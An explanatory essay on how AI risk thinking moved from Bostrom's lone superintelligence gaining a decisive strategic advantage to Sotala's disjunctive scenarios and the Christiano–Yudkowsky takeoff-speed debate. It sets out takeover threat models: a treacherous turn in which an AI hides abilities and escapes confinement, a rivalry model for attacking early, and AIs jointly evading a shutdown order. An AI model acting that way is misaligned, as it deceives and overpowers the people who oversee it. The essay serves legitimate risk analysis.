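# How AI risk researchers turned from single-system takeover to gradual and multipolar catastrophe, 2017 to 2021

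## The argument under revision: one AI system that overpowers everyone

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that advanced AI could cause human extinction or some other drastic and permanent loss of humanity's potential. In the mid-2010s, the best-known account of how this could happen was in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom described a single AI system that improves very quickly, gains enough power to overrule every government, company and rival machine, and then pursues goals that nobody wanted it to have. Between 2017 and 2021, a number of researchers who shared his worry stopped believing this account, or at least stopped relying on it. They wrote accounts in which progress is slower, many owners have many AI systems, and sometimes no single machine causes the catastrophe. Whether they removed the world-conquering power at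 the centre of Bostrom's argument or only gave it to somebody else depends on what that power was and which parts of the argument relied on it.

### From human level to superintelligence

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom defined a superintelligence as any intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest, so a chess program does not qualify, however well it plays. The *takeoff* to superintelligence starts when a machine matches an ordinary adult in general intellectual ability and ends when the machine vastly exceeds all of humanity combined. Bostrom called a takeoff fast if it lasts minutes, hours or days, moderate if it lasts months or years, and slow if it lasts decades or centuries. Someone could expect human-level AI only in the distant future and still expect the takeoff to last a week, because how long it lasts is a separate question from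 when it starts.

Bostrom thought a slow takeoff improbable, while conceding that no change of this size has ever happened at such speed. He reasoned from a simple ratio:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is the system's resistance to improvement. Bostrom argued that recalcitrance might well drop around human level. A machine that read with the understanding of a ten-year-old but at the speed of software could master the Library of Congress within weeks, with no improvement to its algorithms. Its owners could also buy more computers. Optimization power would probably rise. At first people do most of the improving, and they try harder as the results get better. Past a point that Bostrom called the crossover, the system does most of the work on itself, and every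 gain in ability adds to the effort behind the next gain.

If that effort is c times the system's intelligence I, and recalcitrance is a constant R, the ratio becomes dI/dt = cI/R. Intelligence then grows exponentially, with a doubling time of (R ln 2)/c, which Bostrom thought might be only seconds in some scenarios. If each improvement instead made the next one proportionally harder, so that R rose in step with I, the same equation would give linear growth rather than an explosion.

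A sudden jump could also happen without feedback. If one missing insight holds up the field for years, a system might go from well below human level to far above it on the day someone finds that insight. Later writers call any jump far above the earlier trend a *discontinuity*.

### From a lead to world domination

Fast growth alone would not let one project rule the world, because if all the leading projects grew equally fast, none would dominate. Bostrom's argument also depended on one project being far ahead of the others. He used the term *decisive strategic advantage* (DSA) for a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination.

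To judge how large a gap might be, he looked at six strategic technologies of the Cold War, from the fission bomb to missiles with several independently aimed warheads. The leader was one to sixty months ahead of its nearest follower. With almost any lead in that range, the first project would finish a takeoff of a few days before the second had begun. But if takeoff lasted several decades, far longer than the lead, many projects would go through it at the same time.

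In a takeoff of intermediate speed, the outcome depends on how progress accelerates. Bostrom supposed a one-year takeoff, with nine months from human level to the crossover and three more to full superintelligence. If one project is six months ahead of the next, the second is still three months short of the crossover when the first reaches superintelligence, and the leader can then disable the competing project. Bostrom does not count a one-year takeoff as fast, but the acceleration near the end makes a modest lead decisive.

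The example assumes that the follower cannot copy the leader. Bostrom granted that imitation usually helps followers, but he thought one that had fallen too far behind might be unable to absorb the leader's advances. An AI system also has no disgruntled employees who could take its secrets elsewhere.

An actor with a DSA might not use it. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949 and might have used its monopoly to establish a world government, by threats or by bargaining. It proposed international control of nuclear technology in 1946, but Stalin refused. Human groups may hold back from conquest because of the losses it would bring, their aversion to risk and their members' distrust of one another. If sixty of a hundred conspirators can seize power and exclude the rest, then thirty-five of the sixty can do the same to the other twenty-five, so each of the hundred has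 reason to keep the existing rules. A unified AI would not have this problem. It need not be averse to risk either, and with a large enough technological lead it could conquer with few losses. Bostrom concluded that a superintelligence with a DSA would be more likely than a human organisation to form a *singleton*, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level.

The idea of a singleton is older and broader than the idea of a machine takeover. In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), Bostrom required only that the agency could prevent threats to its own supremacy and control major features of its domain, such as taxation and territory. A democratic world republic would count, and so would a world with no ruler where all sufficiently advanced individuals and cultures had come to share the same basic values.

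### Wrong goals, and nobody able to correct them

A singleton run by a benevolent machine might be good for people, so Bostrom added two claims about goals to argue that domination would lead to disaster. The *orthogonality thesis* is that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, so a brilliant machine could care only about calculating the digits of pi. Bostrom thought such a machine would be much easier to build than one that values human welfare. The *instrumental convergence thesis* is that some intermediate aims serve almost every final goal: staying in existence, keeping one's goals intact, becoming smarter, and acquiring resources. The machine calculating pi would have reason to acquire more computers. Humans take up material it could use for them, and they might try to switch it off.

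Bostrom used the term *control problem* for the general difficulty of governing what a superintelligence does, and *value-loading problem* for the task of giving it suitable goals. The usual word today is *alignment*. A narrower term, *intent alignment*, means that an AI system is trying to do what its operators want. Such a system can still do great harm, by mistake or because its operators want something terrible.

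Testing an AI in a confined setting and releasing it only if it behaves well is not a reliable safeguard, because good behaviour is also the best policy for a hostile AI that wants to get out. This makes possible a *treacherous turn*, in which an AI cooperates while it is weak, then strikes without warning once it is strong enough that human opposition no longer matters. It need not have planned this from the start. Bostrom imagined a machine whose goal is to make its sponsor happy. For a long time it gives helpful answers and earns money, because it knows no better way to reach that goal. Then it becomes clever enough to think of putting electrodes in the sponsor's brain, and it hides the idea until nobody can interfere.

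In the takeover he sketched, the AI hides its growing abilities from its programmers, persuades or hacks its way onto the internet, and gathers money and human helpers. It attacks openly only when secrecy is no longer useful. After that, nobody can replace it or change its preferences, so humanity has only one chance to get them right.

### Which steps need a sudden jump

Much of this argument holds even if progress is gradual. The two theses about goals do not depend on its speed, and neither does the incentive to feign good behaviour. In Bostrom's own story of how people might fall for a treacherous turn, automated cars and weapons steadily improve over years and decades. This gradual progress makes matters worse, because everyone is convinced by a long record of smarter machines being safer that the next one will be safe too.

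Bostrom said that takeoff speed matters mainly because it affects whether a lead becomes a DSA, and that with a fast or moderate takeoff one project would probably gain a DSA. Takeoff speed matters in the same way for what he called *superpowers*, such as strategic planning, hacking or technology research at a level beyond the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation. At most one agent can have a given superpower at a time, and if everybody's machines improve together, nobody has one, however clever the machines become. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, criticised the notion of superpowers in 2019. A project could gain a DSA without a sudden jump, as the one-year example shows, but without a jump or a late acceleration there is little reason to expect one project to outgrow all the others. Tom Adamczewski later put this dependence on takeoff speed at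 the centre of his analysis of how the case for AI risk had changed.

People's chances of correcting a faulty system depend on how fast the takeoff is. A slow takeoff would give them time to try one safety method after another, train experts and negotiate treaties. In a moderate one they could use only the institutions and security systems they already had, and in a fast one only preparations made beforehand. But extra time helps only if somebody notices the fault, and if the machine hides its aims, the fault could go unnoticed for decades.

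### Doubts before the revision

The economist Robin Hanson had disputed the sudden jump for years before Bostrom's book appeared. His opponent was Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist on whom Bostrom drew, and their collected exchanges include a live debate from 2011. Bryan Caplan, another economist, sided with Hanson on Econlib (2013), arguing that superintelligence, if it came at all, would come in a gradual and decentralised way, with no dramatic advantage for whoever got there first. Hanson's main reason, as he explained in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, was that innovation consists mostly of many small things and only rarely of a big one. He had also worked in AI for nine years, and in a passage that Katja Grace (2014) quoted in *Superintelligence 7*, he recalled never having seen a choice of system architecture make a huge difference compared with other reasonable choices.

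Grace's post was part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book and included a dissent by Paul Christiano, who later wrote one of the most influential revised accounts. Christiano argued that new technologies normally spread because a small group with a technical edge still does research more slowly than the rest of the world. A team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete everyone else, which he thought conceivable but unlikely.

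One commenter replied that a project need not out-produce the world if it can steal from it or overpower the armies that matter. Christiano answered that an economically dominant firm was more likely to have its own assets seized by force. But he allowed that if AI research suddenly became far more valuable than everything else, a company's share of the world's resources might jump from 0.01% to 90% overnight. He also agreed with Bostrom that very fast changes in capability would lead to a decisive strategic advantage (DSA), especially if they took the world by surprise. The two men therefore disagreed mainly about whether such a jump would happen, and much less about its effects.

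Grace added a point that does not depend on speed. Copies of one AI program might together be far more capable than all of humanity without giving anyone a strategic advantage, because different parties control the copies. She noted that technologies usually turn out this way.

Bostrom himself gave one of his fifteen chapters to *multipolar* outcomes, in which several actors of comparable power remain, rather than *unipolar* ones, in which a single actor dominates. He did not find them reassuring, because machines that do all human work more cheaply would push wages below subsistence. He compared workers to horses in the United States, whose number fell from about 26 million in 1915 to 2 million by the early 1950s. Humans, unlike horses, own capital. But Bostrom reasoned that if the control problem remained unsolved, machines would probably earn higher returns than people, and their share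 of the economy would approach one hundred percent. People might still grow richer in absolute terms as long as the machines respected their property.

This is already a gradual loss of the world with no single conqueror. But Bostrom set it after the arrival of advanced machine intelligence, and he thought such a world might still end in a singleton, through a treaty or the victory of one coalition. At the end of the chapter he returned to the problem of keeping one superintelligent system safe. Others kept working on multipolar scenarios. In January 2015 the forecasting group AI Impacts held a workshop with Hanson and listed research projects on how such scenarios might arise, what would happen in them and what safety would mean there.

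### Who holds the advantage, and over whom

Even in Bostrom's account, it is not always clear who wins. He asked whether one *project* would gain a decisive strategic advantage, then pointed out that the *system* holds the power more directly and might turn on the project that built it. The project itself is also directed by people. The Manhattan Project employed about 130,000 people at its peak, but they answered to the US military, which answered to an elected government.

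Any later account must therefore specify who gains the advantage, over whom, how, and when it becomes irreversible. The advantage could belong to one system, one project or state, AI systems jointly, or nobody. Some invented cases illustrate these differences.

Bostrom most feared that a single AI system would secretly become able to overpower everyone, including its makers. For example, a laboratory's research model might copy itself onto rented servers, hire people who never learn whom they work for, and build a weapon that no army can defend against. Once the weapon was ready, it would be too late to stop the system, perhaps weeks before anybody noticed.

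Even a perfectly intent-aligned AI, one that always does what its operator intends, could let that operator overpower everyone else. A government could ask it for a way to disable every other country's missiles, use that method overnight and dictate terms the next morning. The rest of the world would have lost as soon as it could no longer retaliate. The operator could also be a company or an alliance.

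In a multipolar scenario, thousands of AI systems built by rival firms might run the ports, power grids and payment networks. No system could defeat the others, but together they would have the advantage over humans, who would have forgotten how to do the work themselves. If a parliament ordered one system shut down, the others would get around the order, because each does better with less human interference. People would have handed over this advantage one task at a time, so it would be hard to identify the year in which it became too late to take it back.

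In the last case, every farming company has an obedient AI manager, and all the managers pump from the same aquifers because a firm that pumps less goes bankrupt. Any owner could switch off the machine, but none can afford to, and one summer the wells run dry and harvests fail everywhere. Nobody ever had the power to impose this on anyone else. The farmers could have prevented it by agreeing to pump less, whereas in the case of the ports and power grids the machines would win even against a united humanity. The farmers' world lacks the ability to solve global coordination problems, which Bostrom took to be the one thing all singletons have in common. The damage becomes irreversible when the water is gone, regardless of who is in charge by then.

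## 2016 to 2018: Many routes to catastrophe and a lower threshold than world domination

Kaj Sotala, a researcher with funding from the Foundational Research Institute, thought that people who worried about AI relied too heavily on Bostrom's takeover story, though he never rejected it. In April 2016 he began a series of blog posts, *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, on the different ways AI systems could gain power over humans. In the first posts he looked for more routes to a decisive strategic advantage (DSA). In 2018 he turned this material into a book chapter, *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, where he also argued that an AI could cause a catastrophe without a DSA.

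### One detailed story or several

Sotala was answering a common criticism of the usual account, in which an AI must escape from confinement, become powerful enough to take over the world, and do it before anybody notices. Critics objected that all of these events have to occur, and some dismissed the whole account once they had found one step they doubted. The objection has some merit, because a story with five steps, each with a 60% chance once the earlier ones have happened, has only about an 8% chance overall. *Burdensome details*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, explains that extra detail can make a story sound more plausible while making it less probable. Sotala conceded this point to the critics in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* (2018).

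Multiplying the probabilities of steps can also mislead. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver published "Trump's Six Stages of Doom", which gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. That is roughly the chance of getting through six stages with even odds at each. But a candidate who survives the first few stages has probably turned out stronger than expected, so his odds at the next stage are better than even. Yudkowsky named this kind of mistake the Multiple-Stage Fallacy.

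Sotala replied, without disputing the arithmetic, that there are several stories and any one of them would be enough. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls a risk model *conjunctive* if disaster requires all of several conditions, as in Joseph Carlsmith's later six-step estimate, and *disjunctive* if any one of them is enough. Suppose there are four independent routes to catastrophe, each with a 5% chance. The chance that none of them happens is 0.95⁴, or 81.5%, so the total risk is 18.5%. Proving one route impossible only lowers the total to 14.3%.

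Those figures hold only if the routes are independent. If all four result from a single cause with a 5% chance of being present, they occur together or not at all, and the total is only 5%.

Sotala divided the case for AI risk into a capability claim, that an AI could become able to do great harm, and a value claim, that it might act on values that conflict with humanity's. All his routes to catastrophe need both the capability and the conflicting values. The division follows a model by Tony Barrett and Seth Baum, who used a fault tree, an engineering diagram with an accident at the top and the conditions for it branching out below. In their tree, catastrophe requires that an AI improve itself into a superintelligence with a DSA and that its actions be unsafe. Sotala found many more ways to meet the first condition and left the second outside the scope of his chapter.

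Suppose, then, that there is a 10% chance that AI systems have dangerous values, and that each of four capability routes independently has a 50% chance of opening up. Each route still carries a 5% risk, but the total is 10% × (1 − 0.5⁴), or 9.4%, and adding more routes could never raise it above 10%. The disjunctive argument is therefore a good reply to people who dismiss AI risk because they doubt a sudden jump in capability, but not to people who dismiss it because they expect developers to get the goals right.

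In the discussion of *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* on the forum LessWrong, a critic complained that the individual routes were still "highly conjunctive". The critic argued that large software projects crash, corrupt their data and lock up, so an AI would have to avoid all these failures on its first attempt to break out, or its operators would have to repair it and switch it back on. The critic also thought that Sotala had left out everything people might do to correct the problem. Sotala answered that one has to work out what would happen without intervention before deciding where to intervene. He also asked whether the critic was assuming a single AI that nobody would ever release on purpose. His reply is fair on the crashes, since operators do repair useful software and there may be many attempts, but it doesn't include an estimate of how well people would respond.

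### Enough power for a catastrophe

In *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)* (2016), Sotala argued that a hard takeoff, by which he meant one too fast for humans to keep control, would be sufficient but not necessary for an AI to gain a decisive strategic advantage (DSA). The AI needs enough offensive ability to overcome humanity's defences, and if attack is easier than defence, a small lead in one important field might be enough. He cited the security writer Bruce Schneier, who had observed that defenders must succeed every time while an attacker needs to succeed only once. Schneier had also said that society usually wins anyway, because attackers cannot do enough damage to bring it down. Sotala's argument therefore depends on technology advancing to the point where they can.

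How much ability an AI needs also depends on its goals. An AI that cares only about the digits of pi might accept enormous destruction. One that values the happiness of people now alive would have to find a gentler way to take over, which is probably harder. Either AI has to survive its own attack, and if it runs on electricity from power stations that humans operate, wrecking the economy would disable it too. Vadim Kosoy, commenting on the post, pointed out that this dependence protects people less as they automate more of their infrastructure.

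In the chapter, Sotala argued that an AI could cause a catastrophe without dominating the world. He gave the example of an AI that destroys most of humanity and itself in the same attack. Because it never dominates the world, it never has a decisive strategic advantage (DSA) by Bostrom's definition. Sotala therefore introduced the *major strategic advantage* (MSA), which an AI has once its technology and other strengths are enough to pose a catastrophic risk to human society. He counted a risk as catastrophic if it might seriously harm people's well-being worldwide and kill at least ten million people.

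This threshold is much lower, and some governments already meet it. Sotala noted that the American and Russian nuclear arsenals could probably kill most of humanity. He thought that causing such a disaster did not require superhuman ability, and that the values of the people in key positions had prevented one so far.

An AI with an MSA need not be a superintelligence. It could be mediocre at most things if it were good enough at what Sotala called *crucial capabilities*. He named biological warfare, cyberwarfare and social manipulation, and assumed there were others. The skill required depends on the defences of the time. For cyberwarfare, he cited the WannaCry program, which in 2017 infected more than 230,000 computers in over 150 countries and disrupted health care. For manipulation, he cited research in which a computer model judged people's personalities from their Facebook likes more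 accurately than their friends did. One capability can also make up for the lack of another. For example, a persuasive AI can recruit people with the skills it lacks.

Sotala lowered the threshold partly because people might conclude that most work on AI safety was irrelevant if it turned out that an AI could hardly ever gain a DSA. Some defences might also prevent world domination without preventing tens of millions of deaths. He judged an MSA much more likely than a DSA, but did not estimate how much more likely. By definition it is at least as likely, since any AI able to conquer the world could also kill ten million people. He added that the smaller disaster could lead to the larger one. Even if people managed to shut down the first AI, the chaos after its attack could leave institutions too weak to control the next.

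### Where the power comes from

Sotala's table of alternatives has five headings: the level of advantage, the capability threshold at which an AI stops cooperating, the source of its capability, the way it becomes autonomous, and the number of AIs. The table's finest divisions allow 324 combinations, even without the threshold, which is a matter of degree. Some of these make little sense. Each of the others is the kind of detailed story that critics find improbable, but the argument rests on all of them taken together.

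Three of the sources of capability involve the familiar rapid takeoff of a single AI. In the first, someone finds an algorithm that suddenly makes it possible to run thousands or millions of copies of an AI on cheap existing hardware. In the second, machines design faster machines, and in the third, they design more intelligent ones. The fourth source is crucial capabilities. The last two involve AI systems gaining power inside the ordinary economy.

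*Disjunctive AI scenarios* (Sotala, 2017) developed one of these, a *collective takeoff*, from the work of two sceptics about the lone superintelligence. Magnus Vinding had argued that thirty humans without accumulated culture would have about as little control over the Earth as thirty chimpanzees do. He thought that what people call human intelligence is mostly the ability to draw on tools and knowledge from millions of others, so an AI would do best by trading with human society. J. Storrs Hall had made a similar economic argument but thought that the trade might not last. To a digital mind that thinks a thousand times as fast as a person, an hour of human work would seem to take a month and a half, so it would rather hire another digital mind. Hall imagined an AI economy growing from the equivalent of 30,000 humans to about 5 billion in a decade. Sotala wrote that even if no member of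 this economy could achieve a DSA alone, the community could achieve one collectively.

Vinding thought that an economy depends on a lot of know-how that nobody has written down, and that machines would take a long time to learn it. Sotala found this less convincing than he would have a few years earlier. He thought such know-how was largely pattern recognition, which machine learning was getting good at, and that companies would rebuild their operations to give AI the data it needed. Another commenter argued that AIs trading only with each other would still need physical goods, so slow factories and transport might stretch the takeoff over several decades. If so, people would have more time to react, but the AIs would still have reason to replace them.

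The other route is a gradual shift of power. Businesses automate because machines are cheaper, faster or more accurate, and they give the systems as much autonomy as the job requires, which forces competitors to do the same. Sotala feared a "race to the bottom of human control" in which companies or states remove people from decisions to get ahead of one another.

This changes the role of confinement, which the AI defeats by cunning in Bostrom's story. In the second post of the 2016 series, Sotala listed reasons why people might choose to let an AI out. They might want the profit, think it wrong to imprison a mind, believe the AI was safe, or be desperate, perhaps because they were dying or losing a war. In the chapter he added that criminals and terrorists might release one. The risk of malfunction would deter some firms but not all. After the trading company Knight Capital lost $440 million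 through a software fault in 2012, other firms still trusted algorithms with large sums. An AI could also be in control while still confined, if its advice had always been right and no official wanted the blame for ignoring it.

Sotala expected several AIs to exist, because competition was too fierce for one group to keep a large lead for long. In *AI risk model*, Sotala (2016) found it hard to draw a line between one AI and many, and in the chapter he counted any number of copies with the same goals as a single AI. He did not think having more AIs made people safer. If confinement works 95% of the time, the chance that it works on all twenty of a set of independently built AIs is only 36%. Well-aligned AIs might help defend people against the others, but if few of the AIs cared about human values, humans would just be caught in the fighting between them. A commenter suggested keeping humans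 involved at the points where specialised AIs connect. Sotala answered that competitors with more autonomous AI could outperform a system that had to wait for slow humans. The commenter replied that organisations tend to keep humans involved anyway, because they need the systems to serve their aims.

### Four example scenarios

Sotala combined the entries in his table into four short stories.

| Scenario | Advantage | Number of AIs | Source of power | How the AI becomes autonomous |
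|---|---|---|---|---|
| The classic takeover | Decisive | One | Intelligence explosion | It escapes |
| The gradual takeover | Major | Many | Gradual shift of power | People release it for economic reasons |
| The wars of the desperate AIs | Major | Many | Crucial capabilities | They escape |
| Is humanity feeling lucky? | Decisive | One | Crucial capabilities | It stays confined but is effectively in control |

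Bostrom described the classic takeover. In the gradual takeover, companies, governments and individuals hand one function after another to machines until they depend on the machines, which end up making all the decisions. People know this is risky but continue because it is profitable and the machines are good at giving them what they want.

In the "wars of the desperate AIs" scenario, many developers build unaligned prototypes of modest ability. Each prototype attacks early, with little hope of success, because it suspects that a more capable one will soon exist. People contain them all, but only after catastrophic damage. Each AI has its own separate advantage, and none ends up in power.

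In "Is humanity feeling lucky?", Google follows the recommendations of a strategy AI. The advice makes the company more powerful and then more reckless, while code that nobody quite understands sabotages other people's AI projects. Google becomes the dominant world power. Sotala's table lists the advantage as belonging to one AI, though an outsider would see a company that had conquered the world. As in Bostrom's book, it is unclear whether the project or its system holds the power.

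In these examples, a single AI always has a decisive advantage, while many AIs always have only a major one. However, the chapter says a collective takeoff could give many AIs a decisive advantage.

### Why rivals might attack early

In Bostrom's treacherous turn, a hostile AI cooperates until it is strong enough to win. Sotala thought that competition could make waiting irrational. Suppose an AI has a 20% chance of success if it attacks now and a 30% chance if it prepares for another year. With no rivals, it waits. But if there is a 40% risk that a rival moves first during that year and leaves it with no chance, waiting gives only 0.6 × 30%, or 18%, so it attacks now. Given the same 20% and 30% chances, attacking now is better whenever the risk of a rival moving first exceeds one third.

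The AI also has the option of never attacking. Sotala used a simple model from Carl Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*. If P is the AI's estimate of its chance of success and U is the value it places on an outcome, it attacks when

P × U(success) + (1 − P) × U(failure) > U(cooperation)

If success is worth 1 to the AI, failure 0 and permanent cooperation 0.32, an AI without a rival never attacks, because even the well-prepared attack is worth only 0.30. A 40% risk that a rival takes over and leaves the AI nothing reduces the value of cooperation to 0.6 × 0.32, or about 0.19. The immediate attack, worth 0.20, is then the better choice. Rivalry can therefore make an AI attack at once when it would otherwise have cooperated indefinitely. Shulman proposed building systems whose demands are easy to satisfy, which would raise the value of cooperation.

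An AI may also have aims short of conquest. It might only want enough independence to survive a stronger AI's takeover, or it might extort resources while it controls an organisation that nobody can attack without enormous collateral damage. A major strategic advantage (MSA) could be enough for either.

The argument assumes that the AI can judge how close its rivals are and cannot make a deal with them. It also offers some hope, because an attack with a 20% chance of success would probably fail, and the failure would warn people while they could still respond. In Bostrom's treacherous turn, people would get no such warning. But Sotala worried that the failed attempt might itself kill hundreds of millions of people and damage the institutions that would have to respond.

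### Whether the gradual takeover is only a major advantage

Catastrophe through a decisive strategic advantage was now one scenario among several. No AI needs such an advantage in the wars of the desperate AIs, or when an AI destroys itself along with its victims. In a collective takeoff, AI systems hold the advantage jointly.

The gradual takeover is harder to classify as a decisive or a major advantage. In 2016 Sotala counted the gradual shift of power among four ways for AIs to gain a decisive advantage. In the corresponding section of the 2018 chapter, he explained that AIs would gain a decisive advantage if people voluntarily gave them enough power, and perhaps a major one if people gave them less. Yet in the example scenario the AIs have only a major advantage, even though they make all the decisions.

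There are reasons for the lower rating. World domination is hard to achieve, and *Decisive strategic advantage*, another Effective Altruism Forum entry, suggests that it may require being safe from all existing and future attacks, which is much harder than gaining the power to destroy. Many AIs with different owners and purposes might not act together, and none of them could command the rest. People who depend on a system may also be able to switch it off if they accept the disruption. A country that shut down its automated ports and power grids might have food shortages for a year and then recover.

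But if people in Sotala's scenario can no longer run what they have handed over, and the machines can resist any attempt to take it back, humanity has lost to the AIs jointly, however power is divided among them. *Modeling failure modes of high level machine intelligence*, a later paper, allows for a decisive strategic advantage held by a coalition of AIs, possibly with some humans, as well as by a single AI. Sotala's AIs might not deliberately form a coalition, but his collective takeoff requires only that they trade.

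The MSA is also the wrong measure for this story because it is defined by deaths. A gradual takeover could permanently end humanity's control of its future while leaving everyone alive and comfortable. Adam Bales (2025), a philosopher at Oxford, cites Toby Ord's view that a permanent dystopian dictatorship would be an existential catastrophe, and such a regime need not kill ten million people. "Major" reasonably describes the years in which people could still reclaim the decisions, though with terrible harm, but not the time after they no longer could. Sotala did not say when that change would happen. Paul Christiano's 2019 failure story would describe the same slow loss of control.

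## 2017 to 2021: Whether AI would transform the world before superintelligence

Sotala had shown how an AI might become dangerous without a sudden jump in capability, but he did not try to settle how likely such a jump was. Yudkowsky and Hanson had argued about that for years, and they resumed the argument because of AlphaGo Zero, a program for playing the board game Go that Google's DeepMind laboratory presented in October 2017. AlphaGo Zero learned only by playing against itself, whereas its predecessors had learned partly from records of human games. Training on four of Google's specialised chips, it reached a superhuman level after three days.

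### What a Go program was evidence for

Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, counted AlphaGo Zero as a point against Hanson. As he understood Hanson's position, no single laboratory could pull far ahead, because a capable AI would need a great deal of accumulated knowledge and many components from specialised companies. DeepMind had thrown away everything people had learned about Go over centuries, simplified the program, and got a stronger player. Yudkowsky also stressed that Go programs had gone from being no threat to professionals to being far beyond them in about two years, without any of them redesigning itself. He granted that AlphaGo Zero was not a general AI and that Go, a closed game, allows a kind of self-play that most of life does not.

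Hanson thought this was weak evidence about whether one small system could outdo the rest of the world across tasks as varied as those of the whole economy. Computer scientists have long had simple tools that outperform humans at particular jobs, such as sorting lists. AlphaGo Zero was one more, and he expected others. But most useful software, he argued, combines many simple tools in complicated ways, and managing the complexity is the hard part. *How Different AGI Software*, his earlier reply to Yudkowsky about Go, repeated his view that big innovations are rare.

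A commenter suggested watching whether AI systems keep getting more capable without getting more complex. By this standard, later events support Yudkowsky's view, since one fairly simple design, the transformer, now underlies programs that translate, write code and prove theorems. But these programs learned from a huge amount of human writing, so they are closer to Hanson's picture of accumulated knowledge than AlphaGo Zero was.

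In 2021, Christiano tried to measure the jump. He estimated that Go programs had been gaining about 200 points a year on the Elo scale, a rating system from chess. DeepMind's best system stood about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012, which amounted to sixteen years of progress in about five. After allowing for better hardware and flaws in the ratings, he guessed that the system was about ten years ahead of schedule. He attributed the jump to money, because a large laboratory had entered a field where individual programmers had done the work. He did not expect such jumps in a field where everyone was already spending heavily.

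### A test based on economic growth

Four months after the AlphaGo Zero exchange, Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, turned the disagreement into a forecast about the world economy. He defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. He likewise expected an eight-year doubling before a two-year doubling.

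An economy that doubles in four years grows about 19% a year, and one that doubles in a single year grows 100%. The world economy now grows at roughly 3% a year, which doubles it in about 23 years. In a slow takeoff, growth would run at about six times today's rate for years before becoming explosive. In a fast takeoff, as Christiano pictured it, growth could go from 3% to 3,000% without stopping at 30%.

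The word "slow" misled some readers. Christiano meant a takeoff of a few years, which Bostrom would have called moderate. He warned that people could easily fail to cope with changes that fast unless they prepared in advance. He also said that a slow takeoff means AI has a larger impact *sooner*, because systems short of superintelligence would already be changing the world. Yudkowsky called this phrasing disingenuous because the impact comes sooner relative to superintelligence, but not necessarily sooner on the calendar. People who expect a slow takeoff often expect superintelligence later. He is right about the calendar, but anyone planning for the world in which superintelligence arrives needs to know the relative timing.

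Christiano was not certain of his view. The blogger Scott Alexander reported in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* that Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance. Christiano himself mentioned 30%, and 10% to 20% for the more extreme version that Yudkowsky expected. He had meant the four-year threshold to be more abrupt than anything in economic history, but AI Impacts checked it against estimates of past world output and found two comparable accelerations, both around the time of the agricultural revolution. Christiano conceded the point but doubted that the figures for such early periods were reliable.

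### Slightly worse machines come first

Christiano's main argument was that before anybody builds an incredibly intelligent AI, somebody will build a slightly worse one that already transforms the world. The slightly worse AI would raise growth almost as much as the better one and give its owner almost as much military power. Investors would have a strong incentive to fund it. If a project can raise a given sum to train a system able to take over the world, then six months earlier somebody could have raised half as much to train one that only transforms it, and earned enormous profits in those six months.

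Yudkowsky went through the essay in an online chat in September 2021, then argued with Christiano on and off until November. He accepted that a slightly worse AI would come first, but not that its effects would be only slightly smaller. He pointed out that a year before Bitcoin, no cryptocurrency with 95% of its ideas had handled a tenth as many transactions, and that the Wright brothers had not first built prototypes that flew a fifth as fast as the one that worked. He also thought that laws and bureaucracy would keep most of the benefits of intermediate AI out of the economy. For example, designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day helps little if approval takes years. He therefore expected economic output to stay close to its trend until an AI was powerful enough to ignore the rules, at which point everyone would die.

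Christiano replied that a prototype like the Wright Flyer has little value at first, and that by the time it has improved enough to matter, many firms are working on it. Nuclear weapons came closer than any other historical technology to what Yudkowsky described, and Christiano regarded them as the most extreme case that was plausible for AI. He thought regulation left plenty of room for growth in factories, solar panels, mining equipment and data centres, and that at least some countries would allow it.

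Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed most about how thoroughly people would search for the way to build powerful AI. Yudkowsky borrowed the investor Peter Thiel's term "secrets" for valuable things that can be discovered but that hardly anyone believes in yet. In Christiano's view, there can be no such secret about powerful AI by the time it is close, and nobody could spend a billion dollars on the crucial approach before anyone else had spent a hundred million. Yudkowsky pointed out that no other team of fifteen with a corporation's chips had been trying to build a system like AlphaGo, although companies were investing billions in better software generally. Christiano's argument is partly about markets, and it becomes stronger as more money goes into the approaches that turn out to matter.

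### Chimpanzees and humans

Yudkowsky's favourite evidence for a sudden jump was human evolution. Humans and chimpanzees have much the same kind of brain, but only humans build nuclear power stations. If a modest change to an ape's brain could have such large effects, a modest change to an AI might too.

Christiano answered that evolution selected chimpanzees for survival and reproduction, not for skill with technology, and that a trait that isn't selected for can change very fast as a side effect of something else. AI developers constantly select for usefulness. If an ability makes a system much more useful, they will look for a crude form of it early, even if they have to give up speed or pay more for computing. Usefulness should therefore rise more smoothly in AI than it did in apes. Some readers who had expected a sudden jump found this the most persuasive part of the essay.

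Yudkowsky thought it did not matter what evolution had selected for. Natural selection had shaped brains for chipping handaxes and outwitting rivals, and with comparatively few added genes, those brains could also do nuclear physics. He concluded that a small change in design can make a system much more general, and that AI researchers might make such a change whether or not they foresaw it. Christiano had given a reason why AI might develop differently, but Yudkowsky thought he had not shown that it would.

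They also disagreed about what had changed in the ape brain. Christiano thought it was mainly size, along with the number of neurons. Yudkowsky objected that elephants have brains three or four times as heavy as ours, and that large dinosaurs could have supported big brains more easily than early humans. He concluded that the underlying algorithms must have improved first, making additional brain tissue more useful and therefore worth growing. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who joined the discussion, pointed out that elephants have fewer synapses than people. She asked whether anyone had calculated how quickly evolution should have produced human intelligence if size were enough, and Yudkowsky had no such calculation available. Without that calculation, human evolution shows that a leap in generality is possible but gives little idea of how likely engineers are to make one.

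### Machines that improve machines

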